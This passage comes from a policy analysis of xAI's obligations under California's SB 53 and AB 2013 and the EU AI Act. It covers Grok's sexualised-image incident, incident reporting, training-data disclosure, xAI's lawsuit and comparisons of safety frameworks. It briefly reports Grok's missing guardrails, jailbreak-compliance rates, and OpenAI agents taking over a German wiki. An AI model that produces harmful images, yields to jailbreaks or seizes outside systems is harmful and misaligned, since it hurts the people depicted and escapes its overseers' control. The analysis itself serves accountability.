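California chose to regulate catastrophic risk in SB 53. A model can do widespread harm to identifiable people without creating a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and its developer then has nothing to report under SB 53.

### Did the images infringe fundamental rights?

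The European definition fits the incident much better. Sexualising someone's photograph without consent affects their dignity, privacy and control over personal data, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects along with the rights of children. EU data protection law exists partly to enforce those rights, and it is hard to see how this use of people's photographs could comply with it. The European Commission wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* that the risks "seem to have materialised, exposing citizens in the EU to serious harm".

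The Commission's draft guidance would make an infringement reportable under this part of the definition only if it interferes significantly with Charter rights "on a large scale". Tens of thousands of images of children would meet even this narrow test. The draft covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models, so it does not bind xAI here. But it interprets the same definition, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* advises companies under both duties to align their reporting.

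xAI could answer that no authority had found an infringement in January. That is correct, and the Act refers to infringements, not allegations. But investigations usually take months or years, while the Code allows 15 days. If companies could wait for a ruling, they would almost never have to report harm to fundamental rights in time for the AI Office to act on it.

xAI could also argue that nothing had malfunctioned, because Grok did what its users asked. The draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. Vergnolle writes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built", which unintentionally helps xAI, because there may have been no such deviation if xAI deliberately left them out. But this reading would reward companies for having no safeguards, since only companies with safeguards would have failures to report. It is also hard to reconcile with the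 draft's inclusion of reasonably foreseeable misuse. People have long used image software to undress photographs of women, so xAI could have foreseen this misuse.

Harm to health is a weaker ground. According to the OECD's January entry, whose analysis is AI-generated, victims reported fear, alienation and distress. Under the draft guidance, psychological illness counts only if it prevents someone from carrying on significant life activities. Some victims may have suffered that badly, but xAI might not have known.

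### Is a fault in the product an incident of the model?

xAI blamed the May 2025 incident on a system prompt and the July one on surrounding code. If such faults do not count as incidents of the model, xAI would have little to report even when Grok caused obvious harm. The Code gives this argument some support, because it states that the safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models "and not AI systems". A system is the product around the model, and the European Commission treats a user interface as part of the system.

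The better reading of the reporting duty includes product faults. The AI Act defines a serious incident as something that happens to an AI system, and Article 55 applies that definition to companies that provide models. People always use a model through a system, so excluding product faults would leave the duty with almost no effect. The Code's test is whether the model's "involvement" led to the harm directly or indirectly, which is broader than whether the model was defective. The root cause analysis it requires must also cover the inputs and any safeguards that failed.

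xAI's own documents point the same way. In both versions of its framework, xAI lists system prompts among the safeguards it builds into its models. Someone who changes or breaks a system prompt has therefore interfered with one of the model's safeguards.

It is less clear whether xAI must report the image incident. The cards for Grok 4.20 and 4.6 list text as the models' output, which suggests that xAI uses a separate model to make images. Image generators usually need much less training compute than the largest language models, so this one may fall below the threshold for systemic risk. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* argues that Grok's reach through X could make it a model with systemic risk whatever its compute. The Commission can designate a model partly on its reach, but until it designates the image generator, this argument does not establish that xAI must report the incident.

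The incident may fall within the chapter because of the language model, even if the image generator falls outside it. Users wrote their requests to Grok on X, and xAI knows whether the language model interpreted those requests and passed them to the image generator. If it did, its involvement indirectly led to the harm.

Release dates may give xAI another defence. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025) gives this deadline for the training summary, and the Act applies it to the other duties too. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and would qualify for the later deadline. Grok 4.1 followed in November, and xAI might call it a version of Grok 4. That would be hard to argue, because xAI's own disclosure says training began in about September 2024 for Grok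 4 and about May 2025 for Grok 4.1.

Finally, xAI could argue that the incident falls under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. CREATe, a research centre on copyright and technology, notes that recital 118 of the AI Act places models embedded in very large platforms under that law's risk-management rules. But Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports did not mention Grok, so xAI cannot credibly rely on them.

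On balance, xAI should have reported the incident to the AI Office. It knew about the problem by 9 January at the latest, when it limited the feature, so the initial report was due by 24 January. Images continued to appear in February, which suggests that xAI also owed an update by 21 February. A missed report would probably have had no immediate consequences, since the Commission was lenient with signatories until August. In January the Commission also had no direct power to act against Grok under the AI Act, as heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* explained.

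### How xAI says it will handle incidents

xAI improved the incident section of its framework in June 2026.

| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to detect incidents | Internal tests, automated monitoring, public comments on X | Adds reports from employees, users and companies that build on Grok |
| Investigation | No specific promise | "Will investigate the causes and effects" |
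| Telling authorities | "May notify" law enforcement if xAI decides it is warranted | Will send the incident report to the relevant authorities "when reportable", within the required deadlines |
| Suspending accounts or shutting a system down | May do so | May do so |
| Post-mortem | Optional | Optional |

The December wording was poor for a document in which xAI declared its compliance with SB 53. It omitted Cal OES and the 15-day deadline, and "may notify" is weaker than the law, which requires a report within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. SB 53 bound xAI regardless of the framework's wording.

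The June promise is better but adds nothing to what the law already requires. xAI does not name the authorities, give the deadlines, or explain who decides that an incident is reportable. It also does not define "serious AI safety incidents" or "critical incidents". The first term resembles the EU's and the second resembles California's, but staff could not tell from this text which events fall under which regime. An internal procedure may settle these points.

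The optional post-mortem does not fit the Code, which requires a root cause analysis of every serious incident. xAI promises to investigate causes and effects, which covers much of this analysis, so the mismatch may be only in the wording. But the July 2025 explanation shows that xAI can trace and publish a cause within four days, and it could easily have promised to do so.

Detecting incidents also takes enough staff, and the Code requires signatories to give incident reporting adequate resources. Vergnolle cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. On 30 December that year, xAI published a statement that it monitored Grok's public conversations on X and responded rapidly to risks of the kind its framework covered. At about the same time, users were filling X with sexualised images. The framework dealt mainly with weapons,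 cyberattacks and loss of control, so xAI did not strictly break its word, but anyone watching Grok's public replies would have seen the images.

Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Code's signatories must also take account of "near misses", events that could have become serious incidents but did not. A near miss can require a company to reassess its framework or update a Model Report. So even if xAI was right not to treat the images as a serious incident, it should have considered what they showed about its safeguards. The June framework shows no sign of such a review and does not mention sexualised images.

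### What outsiders can find out

In California, incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The Attorney General or Cal OES may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but neither has to publish them. Cal OES's annual reports will give only anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed, so a reader could not tell from a total of five incidents whether any involved Grok. If the total were zero, Cal OES would have reviewed no incidents from xAI or anyone else, though some might still have occurred.

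Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Someone who reported a Grok incident might therefore never learn whether xAI had reported it too.

The AI Office also treats incident reports as confidential, but the Commission sometimes confirms that it has received one. According to Hennis, a spokesperson did so in September 2026 for a report from OpenAI, whose agents had taken over a German wiki. The Commission did not reveal when the report arrived or which legal provision it came under, so outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had met a deadline. Hennis doubts that the event met the Act's definition. Companies can also disclose reports themselves. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch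 and Bastians, 2026) describes how OpenAI told both the public and the AI Office about its July 2026 security incident.

xAI could similarly state whether it reported the images, without publishing the report. The Code makes this easier by recognising that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether that principle will hold in practice. A company facing a separate investigation has an obvious reason to be cautious about putting its own account of the causes in writing.

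xAI's silence is therefore weak evidence of a failure to report. The AI Office already knows whether it received anything in January 2026, and it can ask for the records behind xAI's decision. Under the Code, xAI must keep its documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, which in this case means until early 2031.

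## What must xAI disclose about training data and copyright?

xAI must publish a summary of its training data in both the EU and California. It has done so in both places, but it names very few of its sources. In Europe it has published summaries for Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 and a voice model, and apparently none for several earlier models that needed one. Its California disclosure stops at Grok 4.1. xAI is also asking a federal appeals court to block the California law, and the court had not ruled by late November 2026.

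### The duties that remain without a signature

xAI explained its partial signature of the Code in a post on X on 31 July 2025. It wrote that parts of the AI Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly an over-reach". Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Commits to EU's AI Act Safety Chapter* (2025) quotes the post, in which xAI did not identify any particular requirement.

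Part of that complaint concerns the Act itself, which applies to xAI regardless of what it signs. Article 53 requires technical documentation, information for companies that build on Grok, a copyright policy, and a summary of training content that follows the Commission's template. Only the summary has to be public. The AI Office can request the technical documentation, and companies that build on Grok can see what xAI has given them, but outsiders cannot check either.

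The European Commission says companies that follow the Code have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance another way. xAI has given up both advantages for transparency and copyright, so it must persuade the AI Office that its own measures are good enough. It could still use the transparency chapter's Model Documentation Form, which companies can fill in without signing the chapter.

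### Which models have a European summary?

Article 53 began to apply on 2 August 2025. Models already on the EU market by then must comply by 2 August 2027, while newer models need a training-data summary when they enter the market.

| Model | Release | Summary due | Summary published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 and earlier | July 2025 or before | 2 August 2027 | Not yet due |
| Grok Code Fast 1, Grok 4 Fast | August and September 2025 | On EU release | None by early July 2026 |
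| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | On EU release | None by early July 2026 |
| Grok 4.20 | On or before 7 April 2026 | On EU release | None by early July 2026 |
| Grok 4.3 | 27 May 2026, on Google Cloud | On EU release | None by early July 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 in the EU | 14 July 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 | 29 July 2026 in the EU | 29 July 2026 | 29 July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 in the EU | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 |
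| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | On EU release | None easy to find |

Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* identifies the Grok 4.5 summary as xAI's first. If xAI offered the models from Grok Code Fast 1 to Grok 4.3 in Europe, it therefore appears to have missed the deadline for each. It could argue that they were only new versions of Grok 4, whose summary is not due until 2027. That argument is difficult to make for Grok 4.1, which xAI began training separately, and for Grok 4.3, which SpaceXAI names in the Grok 4.6 summary in a field reserved for general-purpose models "available on the market".

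xAI was punctual with the three summaries it did publish. The first version also gives 14 July as the date Grok 4.5 entered the EU market, six days after its launch. If that is right, the latest possible deadline for the model's confidential Model Report was 4 August, not 29 July.

Grok 4.7 has a new base model, so it needs its own summary rather than an update to the Grok 4.5 document. Some smaller products may need one too. xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0* page lists a coding model, Grok Build 0.1, and a preview of a video generator, Grok Imagine 1.5, both released in June 2026. Whether they count as general-purpose models depends on how they were trained and what they can do.

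### What the summaries leave out

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the template is meant to provide a "common minimal baseline". The template requires a published list of the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. xAI's summaries do not contain one. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI described the most relevant domains only by type, such as "patent and technical databases" and "region-specific portals". In the August update, it named one site, X, which belongs to its own group.

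The template also has a field for listing large public datasets. For Grok 4.5 and 4.6, xAI wrote there only that its main source was publicly available material from the internet. It did much better in xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026), which names four datasets:

- Common Voice, a collection of voices recorded by volunteers
- LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of people reading audiobooks
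- VoxPopuli, made from recordings of the European Parliament
- FLEURS, a set of spoken sentences in 102 languages

xAI may have used no ready-made dataset of comparable importance for Grok 4.5. But it ticked "Yes" when asked whether it had used public datasets, so a reader would expect at least one name.

xAI's answers on user data are also incomplete. The company confirms that it trained on data from its other services, but the description that should identify those services mentions only conversations with Grok.

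The size figures reveal little, mainly because of the template. Grok 4.5 is in the highest band for text, images, audio and video, with more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than 1 billion images. Maynard points out that this band has no upper limit, so it also includes an open model with only three billion parameters.

The August update is more informative than the July version. xAI added that it had trained Grok 4.6 on anonymised records of how people work in Cursor. It also gave more detail about its third-party data, which it said includes licensed visual content, material from creators and datasets made for training AI. Finally, it disclosed that its human tutors had used its models to create text and audio conversations for training.

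*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that these summaries are supposed to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. A photographer who reads the Grok 4.6 summary learns that xAI used images from X and from public websites, but not which websites. xAI can reasonably protect trade secrets, but the template already allows for this by asking only for the main domains, not every page. Because they omit the list of main domains, the summaries for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 do not meet the template's requirements.

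The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project examined 80 training data summaries from various companies and found many vague or incomplete. It also notes press reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

### Does xAI have a copyright policy?

EU law generally allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the owner has opted out. The policy that Article 53 requires must explain how the company finds and respects these opt-outs.

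A copyright policy from xAI is not easy to find. That isn't a breach in itself, because Article 53 requires xAI to have a policy but does not expressly require xAI to publish it. The nearest public equivalent is a few sentences in xAI's training summaries.

In early July, xAI's only example of respecting opt-outs was that it does not train on posts by X users who have opted out. This does not protect a photographer whose picture someone else has posted on X. By the end of the month, xAI had added that it follows opt-out instructions when training on material collected from the web, and that it uses a US government list of notorious piracy markets as "a signal" when deciding which sites to exclude.

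These additions address the right problems but leave out practical details. xAI does not name the opt-out methods it recognises, such as robots.txt, a file that sets out what crawlers may collect from a website. It names its crawler "xAI Web Crawler", which sounds more like a description than the exact identifier a website owner would need to block it. It also doesn't say whether its third-party data suppliers had respected opt-outs.

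xAI describes the piracy sites as "persistently and repeatedly infringing copyright", which is nearly the same wording as in the copyright chapter it refused to sign. That chapter relies on findings by European courts and authorities, and signatories commit to excluding the sites. xAI relies on an American list and promises only to take it into account. It seems to have accepted part of the chapter's approach while keeping more discretion.

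### What California's AB 2013 requires

California's separate law on training data, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers far more products than SB 53. It applies to generative AI released to Californians since January 2022, whether free or paid, and has no minimum company size (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets before it releases a new system or substantially changes an existing one. Retraining or fine-tuning counts as a substantial change if it materially affects what the system does or how well it works.

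The summary must cover 12 subjects. xAI addressed most of them in the disclosure that it attached to its December 2025 framework.

| Subject in the statute | xAI's disclosure | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public internet data, third parties, users, contractors and xAI itself | Broad groups, no names |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | Helps to build "maximally truth-seeking" models and speed up science | Too general to be useful |
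| Number of data points | "Trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" | A range, but one for all models |
| Types of data points | Nothing beyond the word "tokens" | Missing |
| Copyright or other intellectual property, or public domain | Some public-domain data, and data xAI has "the necessary rights" to use | Indirect |
| Whether xAI bought or licensed data | It bought or licensed "certain datasets" | Answered |
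| Personal information | Datasets "may incidentally include" it | Evasive |
| Aggregate consumer information | The same wording | Evasive |
| Cleaning or processing, and its purpose | xAI "cleans, processes or modifies" data to help with training | Gives no methods |
| When xAI collected the data | Since March 2023, and still continuing | Answered |
| When xAI first used the data | The month in which training began for each of eight models | Mostly answered |
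| Synthetic data | Used in reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and later training | Answered |

The statute allows ranges, so xAI did not have to give an exact number of tokens. But xAI gives one range for every model from Grok 1 to Grok 4.1, and the top of that range could be more than ten times the bottom, so a reader cannot tell whether the newest model used more data than the first.

The training dates are the most specific part of the disclosure. Training started in about August 2023 for Grok 1 and Grok 1.5, and in about February 2024 for Grok 2. Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 all started in September 2024, which suggests that they share an early stage of training. Grok 4.1 followed in about May 2025. However, the statute requires developers to disclose when they first used the datasets, and xAI could have added new datasets long after training began.

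The answers on rights and personal data are the weakest. The phrase "the necessary rights" does not establish whether the data includes copyrighted works, because a company can have the right to use a copyrighted book. xAI says the data "may incidentally include" personal information, which is a strange description because it also says it trains on data from users. Its list of models also omits image and video generators, although Grok was already making images for the public.

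xAI's best defence is that the law calls for a high-level summary and sets no level of detail for most subjects. That defence is reasonable for the sources and the methods of cleaning. It doesn't explain why xAI omitted the types of data, which it later described for Europe without apparent difficulty.

The disclosure is also out of date. xAI has since released Grok 4.20, 4.3, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, and no newer California disclosure is easy to find. The June 2026 framework doesn't include one, and Popular AI was still linking to the December document on 30 November 2026. xAI might argue that its European summaries for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 serve the same purpose, since the summaries are on its website and cover many of the same subjects. That argument would not cover Grok 4.20, 4.3 or 4.7. Unless xAI has posted disclosures for those three models elsewhere, their absence is a clearer failure than the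 vagueness of the original document.

### xAI's lawsuit against the law

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, as Goodwin (2026), a law firm, reported. xAI makes three constitutional arguments.

xAI argues first that its choice of datasets, and how it uses them, are trade secrets and therefore property. It says that forcing it to publish them would destroy their value, and that the Fifth Amendment forbids this without compensation. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that the datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In a later brief, xAI added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

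xAI's free-speech argument is that the law makes it speak about how it builds Grok. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly designed to do so. Few laws survive that test. xAI also argues that the law is too vague for a company to know how much it must publish.

California answers that the summaries are factual information about a product, which the government can require more easily than other speech. It argues that the summaries help people compare AI systems and understand where biases might come from. On trade secrets, it replies that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

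District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". He also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). But a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success.

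xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. Bernal paused the case in his own court while the appeal continued. The appeals court heard it on 18 November, when Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November. For now, the law still applies to xAI. A win on this appeal would give the company only temporary protection, because neither court has yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

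xAI's own disclosures weaken its trade-secret argument. If the December document satisfies AB 2013, xAI has already complied without revealing anything that a competitor could use. If it doesn't, xAI is breaking the law that it is challenging. xAI can fairly reply that this uncertainty is exactly why the law is too vague. But by July 2026 it was also telling European readers about its types of data, licensing and synthetic data, so it would need to explain why similar information is too sensitive for Californians.

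The case could also affect SB 53. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undermine other disclosure laws. In Tech Policy Press, campaigners who filed a brief supporting AB 2013 argue that a free-speech victory for xAI would become "a roadmap" for attacking SB 53. The risk is real because SB 53 requires companies to publish judgements about danger, which are harder to defend as plain facts than a list of datasets. A ruling based only on trade secrets would threaten SB 53 much less, since the law already lets developers redact trade secrets.

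## How do xAI's documents compare with those of other developers?

xAI's June framework is weaker than OpenAI's and Meta's on two points that matter under both regimes: stating thresholds that outsiders can check, and saying who is responsible. On the use of outside evaluators, none of the three companies promises much. Several of xAI's sentences are nearly identical to OpenAI's, which may explain some of its gaps. Independent reviewers gave xAI a failing grade for safety in July 2026, but they worked from older documents and were not judging compliance with the law.

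OpenAI is the closest comparison, because it wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to serve as both its California framework and the public summary of its framework under the Code. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control.

| | Thresholds | Outside evaluators | Who is responsible |
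|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, June 2026 | Mentions risk tiers, states none | Not mentioned for catastrophic risk | Unspecified "risk owners" |
| OpenAI | Three tiers in words for three of the Code's four risks | May consult them, names none | Two named companies and the board of one |
| Meta | Three levels in words, each tied to conditions | Consults experts "where appropriate" | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |

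### Thresholds

OpenAI publishes three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. A model in the first CBRN tier gives experts at most minor help. A model in the second gives novices meaningfully more help to create known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. A model in the third could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

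Meta rates a model's risk as moderate, high or critical, depending on how far the model could contribute to certain scenarios. In one, an AI system finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need at least a month to find. Meta will release a high-risk model only after confirming that safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. Under the Code, a framework should link risk levels to actions in this way, but xAI's framework contains no such link.

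Neither OpenAI nor Meta gives numbers for its risk tiers. OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds" but does not publish the test scores that would place a model in one. OpenAI also has no tier for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires one, and argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand. Meta withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios and says it is still working out how to balance transparency with security. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that either company has put a model in the right tier.

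In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI concludes that the model would give limited help to someone already trained in biology or chemistry. That conclusion doesn't cover less skilled people, who might gain most from a chatbot's help. OpenAI's second tier concerns novices, and the first of Meta's chemical and biological outcomes covers people of low or moderate skill.

xAI once did better here. The two limits in its December framework were crude, but they were numbers, and neither OpenAI nor Meta offers an equivalent among its published tiers. By dropping them without publishing tiers in their place, xAI went from the most checkable thresholds of the three to the least.

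The Future of Life Institute also reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It judged Anthropic's the most detailed in the industry, with defined thresholds and risk tiers, but advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. It advised Google DeepMind to make its thresholds measurable.

### Outside evaluators

OpenAI writes that it "may" seek outside input through independent evaluations, attempts to break the safeguards of a model near a new tier, and advice to its Safety Advisory Group on a planned release. It names no evaluator. Meta is similarly vague about when it will involve outsiders, but it promises that its report on each model will describe the access it gave to external evaluators. That is arguably more useful than a list of names in a framework, since a company may use different evaluators for each model.

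In December, xAI credited four outside organisations for advice on what Grok should refuse, but not for testing it. xAI removed their names in June. OpenAI now names fewer than four outside organisations.

Even the leading companies have limited independent scrutiny. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic commits to outside checks on whether it followed its own procedures and to external reviews of its risk reports, but a reviewer found "no independent audit" of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind had no formal audit either. Both it and OpenAI offered to pay outside testers, which the institute believes limits the testers' independence. OpenAI disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

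### Who is responsible

Meta explains most clearly who is responsible for managing risk. Its Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the risk assessments, writes the reports and updates the framework. The Chief AI Officer supervises that work and must approve each release. A separate governance team periodically reviews how the company manages risk, and the board of directors oversees compliance. One weakness is that the director who assesses the risk answers to the officer who approves the release. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also objected that the board has no stated power over deployment.

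OpenAI assigns responsibility for compliance to legal entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited under the Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Important changes to the framework also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For details of who decides on a release, OpenAI refers readers to an older document, its Preparedness Framework.

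Reviewers also criticised OpenAI's decision-making structure, because the company's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. They could do so only because OpenAI had disclosed who advises and who decides. xAI has not disclosed comparable information.

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind looks more like xAI on this point, since the institute could not tell which of DeepMind's internal bodies can stop a release independently of senior executives.

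### The wording xAI shares with OpenAI

Three passages in xAI's June framework match OpenAI's almost word for word. In each case, OpenAI then gives information that xAI leaves out.

| What both companies write | What OpenAI adds | What xAI adds |
|---|---|---|
| They review the risk tiers in each category before accepting a remaining risk | The tiers themselves | Nothing |
| They check test results against other evidence, such as attacks by human experts | Consultations with experts and third-party evaluations | Nothing |
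| They have governance structures designed to meet legal requirements | The responsible companies and the board that oversees risk | Nothing |

xAI most likely adapted OpenAI's text. None of the three passages was in xAI's December framework, and the first makes sense only in a document with tiers. The two companies could instead have drawn on a common source. In its footnotes, xAI credits the Code but not OpenAI.

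Neither SB 53 nor the Code forbids a company to borrow wording, and companies that follow the same rules will naturally write similar documents. But the match makes xAI's reference to "risk tiers" weaker evidence that it has tiers it has not published. If the sentence came from OpenAI, it is poor evidence of anything xAI has done. It could also cause xAI trouble in California if xAI has no risk tiers, because xAI has told the public that it reviews them.

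### Where xAI does as well or better

SpaceXAI published results from tests of Grok 4.6 with the safeguards switched off, which is good practice, but other companies do this too. For one of the hacking tests, xAI took its competitors' results from those companies' own cards, which reported how their models performed without safeguards. Meta likewise says it typically assesses models before adding safeguards.

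xAI is more unusual in publishing a direct comparison of safeguards. On its own HackerBench test, Grok 4.6's 6.9 per cent rate of complying with harmful and dual-use requests compares with 22.8 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 35.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A competitor might allow some dual-use requests on purpose, though, because defenders need the answers. xAI also printed results that got worse. Grok 4.6 complied with 3.9 per cent of the requests in StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreak tests, up from 1.5 per cent for Grok 4.5.

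The June framework has two advantages. It includes harmful manipulation among its main risks, however briefly, while Meta's three risk areas leave it out. It also promises that xAI will proceed only if the risks are acceptable, with no exception for competition. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. xAI's promise is worded more firmly, but because xAI never defines "acceptable", it may be just as free to proceed as they are.

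### The AI Safety Index

The best-known rating of these companies is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes about twice a year. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Institute staff gathered the evidence, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The institute set no weights for the indicators. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

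xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and from a D to an F. Its score was 0.65 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and a D- normally starts at 0.7, so it narrowly missed a passing grade. Meta's improvement, from sixth place to fourth, accounts for part of the fall in rank. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, also finished just ahead of xAI, with 0.88 and 0.87.

| Domain | xAI's grade | Reviewers' criticism, or the institute's related finding |
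|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D- | "Gaping holes", with no data on AI research and development and weak attempts to draw out a model's full abilities |
| Current harms | F | Mass generation of child sexual abuse material, and use of Grok to undress people in images, including minors |
| Safety frameworks | D | Some useful threat modelling, but no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body |
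| Existential safety | F | Little evidence that xAI engages with the subject |
| Governance and accountability | F | Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy |
| Information sharing | D | Reassuring public statements by xAI's leaders did not match its commercial conduct and its stance on legislation |

xAI might have improved some of these grades by answering the survey, which five of the nine companies did. It was the first time since the index's first edition that xAI had not replied. Its silence probably cost it twice, because the survey lets a company describe practices it has not published, and taking part is itself one of the indicators for information sharing.

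Some of the criticism is now out of date because its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards and the current framework. The objection about AI research no longer fully holds, because SpaceXAI reports three internal tests of how well the model does such work in the Grok 4.6 card. In one, which required real changes to the software that runs xAI's models, Grok 4.6 scored 46.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.1 per cent.

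xAI presents these scores as a reason to use Grok. Meta treats the same ability as a danger sign, because a company whose AI speeds up its own development could find new abilities emerging faster than it can test for them. xAI has therefore published data of the kind the reviewers wanted, without the risk assessment that should go with it.

The criticism of xAI's governance is more justified now than it was in June. The framework the reviewers assessed at least provided for periodic audits by risk owners, and xAI has since removed that provision. A new edition of the index might raise xAI's grade for risk assessment slightly, but there is no obvious reason for it to raise the grade for safety frameworks.

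### What the grades show about compliance

A low grade does not show that a company broke the law. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a list of the relevant provisions in the Code and SB 53 only as background and told them to use their own judgement. Several indicators have no counterpart in either regime, such as those on military uses of AI and on whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence. The failing grade for current harms is based largely on the sexualised images, which SB 53 almost certainly does not cover.

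No company scored above a C+ overall. None had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review, though neither the Code nor SB 53 requires one. The grades can be an imprecise measure of a company's documents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no safety framework and received a D- in that domain, partly because reviewers credited them for having dedicated safety teams. xAI received a D for its framework, one step higher.

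The index's written reasons are more useful than its letter grades. When a reviewer writes that xAI identifies no decision-maker, readers can check that claim against xAI's framework and against the Code, which requires companies to allocate responsibility. The grades are harder to check because the institute keeps each expert's marks confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the panel agreed about xAI or whether one severe reviewer lowered its grade.

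Other ratings are less informative about xAI's compliance. For its framework grades, the institute used indicators from SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit that publishes its own ranking of companies' frameworks. SaferAI's four headings (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process) overlap with the Code's commitments but are not a checklist of legal requirements. The institute also cites Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index as a baseline for how open developers are about their models. The two editions it cites, from October 2023 and May 2024, came out before either regime's duties applied and before any of the xAI documents discussed here.

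The template that METR drew from the Code and SB 53 could serve as a more direct checklist, although METR did not design it to score developers. METR warns that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could therefore fill in every heading and satisfy a reviewer who checks only for completeness without making its models safe enough.

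## Who can enforce the present rules, and what have they done?

California's Attorney General enforces SB 53, and the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on models through its AI Office. The Commission has much stronger powers. It can demand documents, test Grok, order changes and impose fines that could reach hundreds of millions of euros, whereas California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Published accounts of AI Act enforcement do not name xAI as a target, and the known investigations into Grok's sexualised images are based on other laws.

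### The Commission's powers over models

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the Commission could not enforce Articles 53 and 55 until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers, backed by fines.

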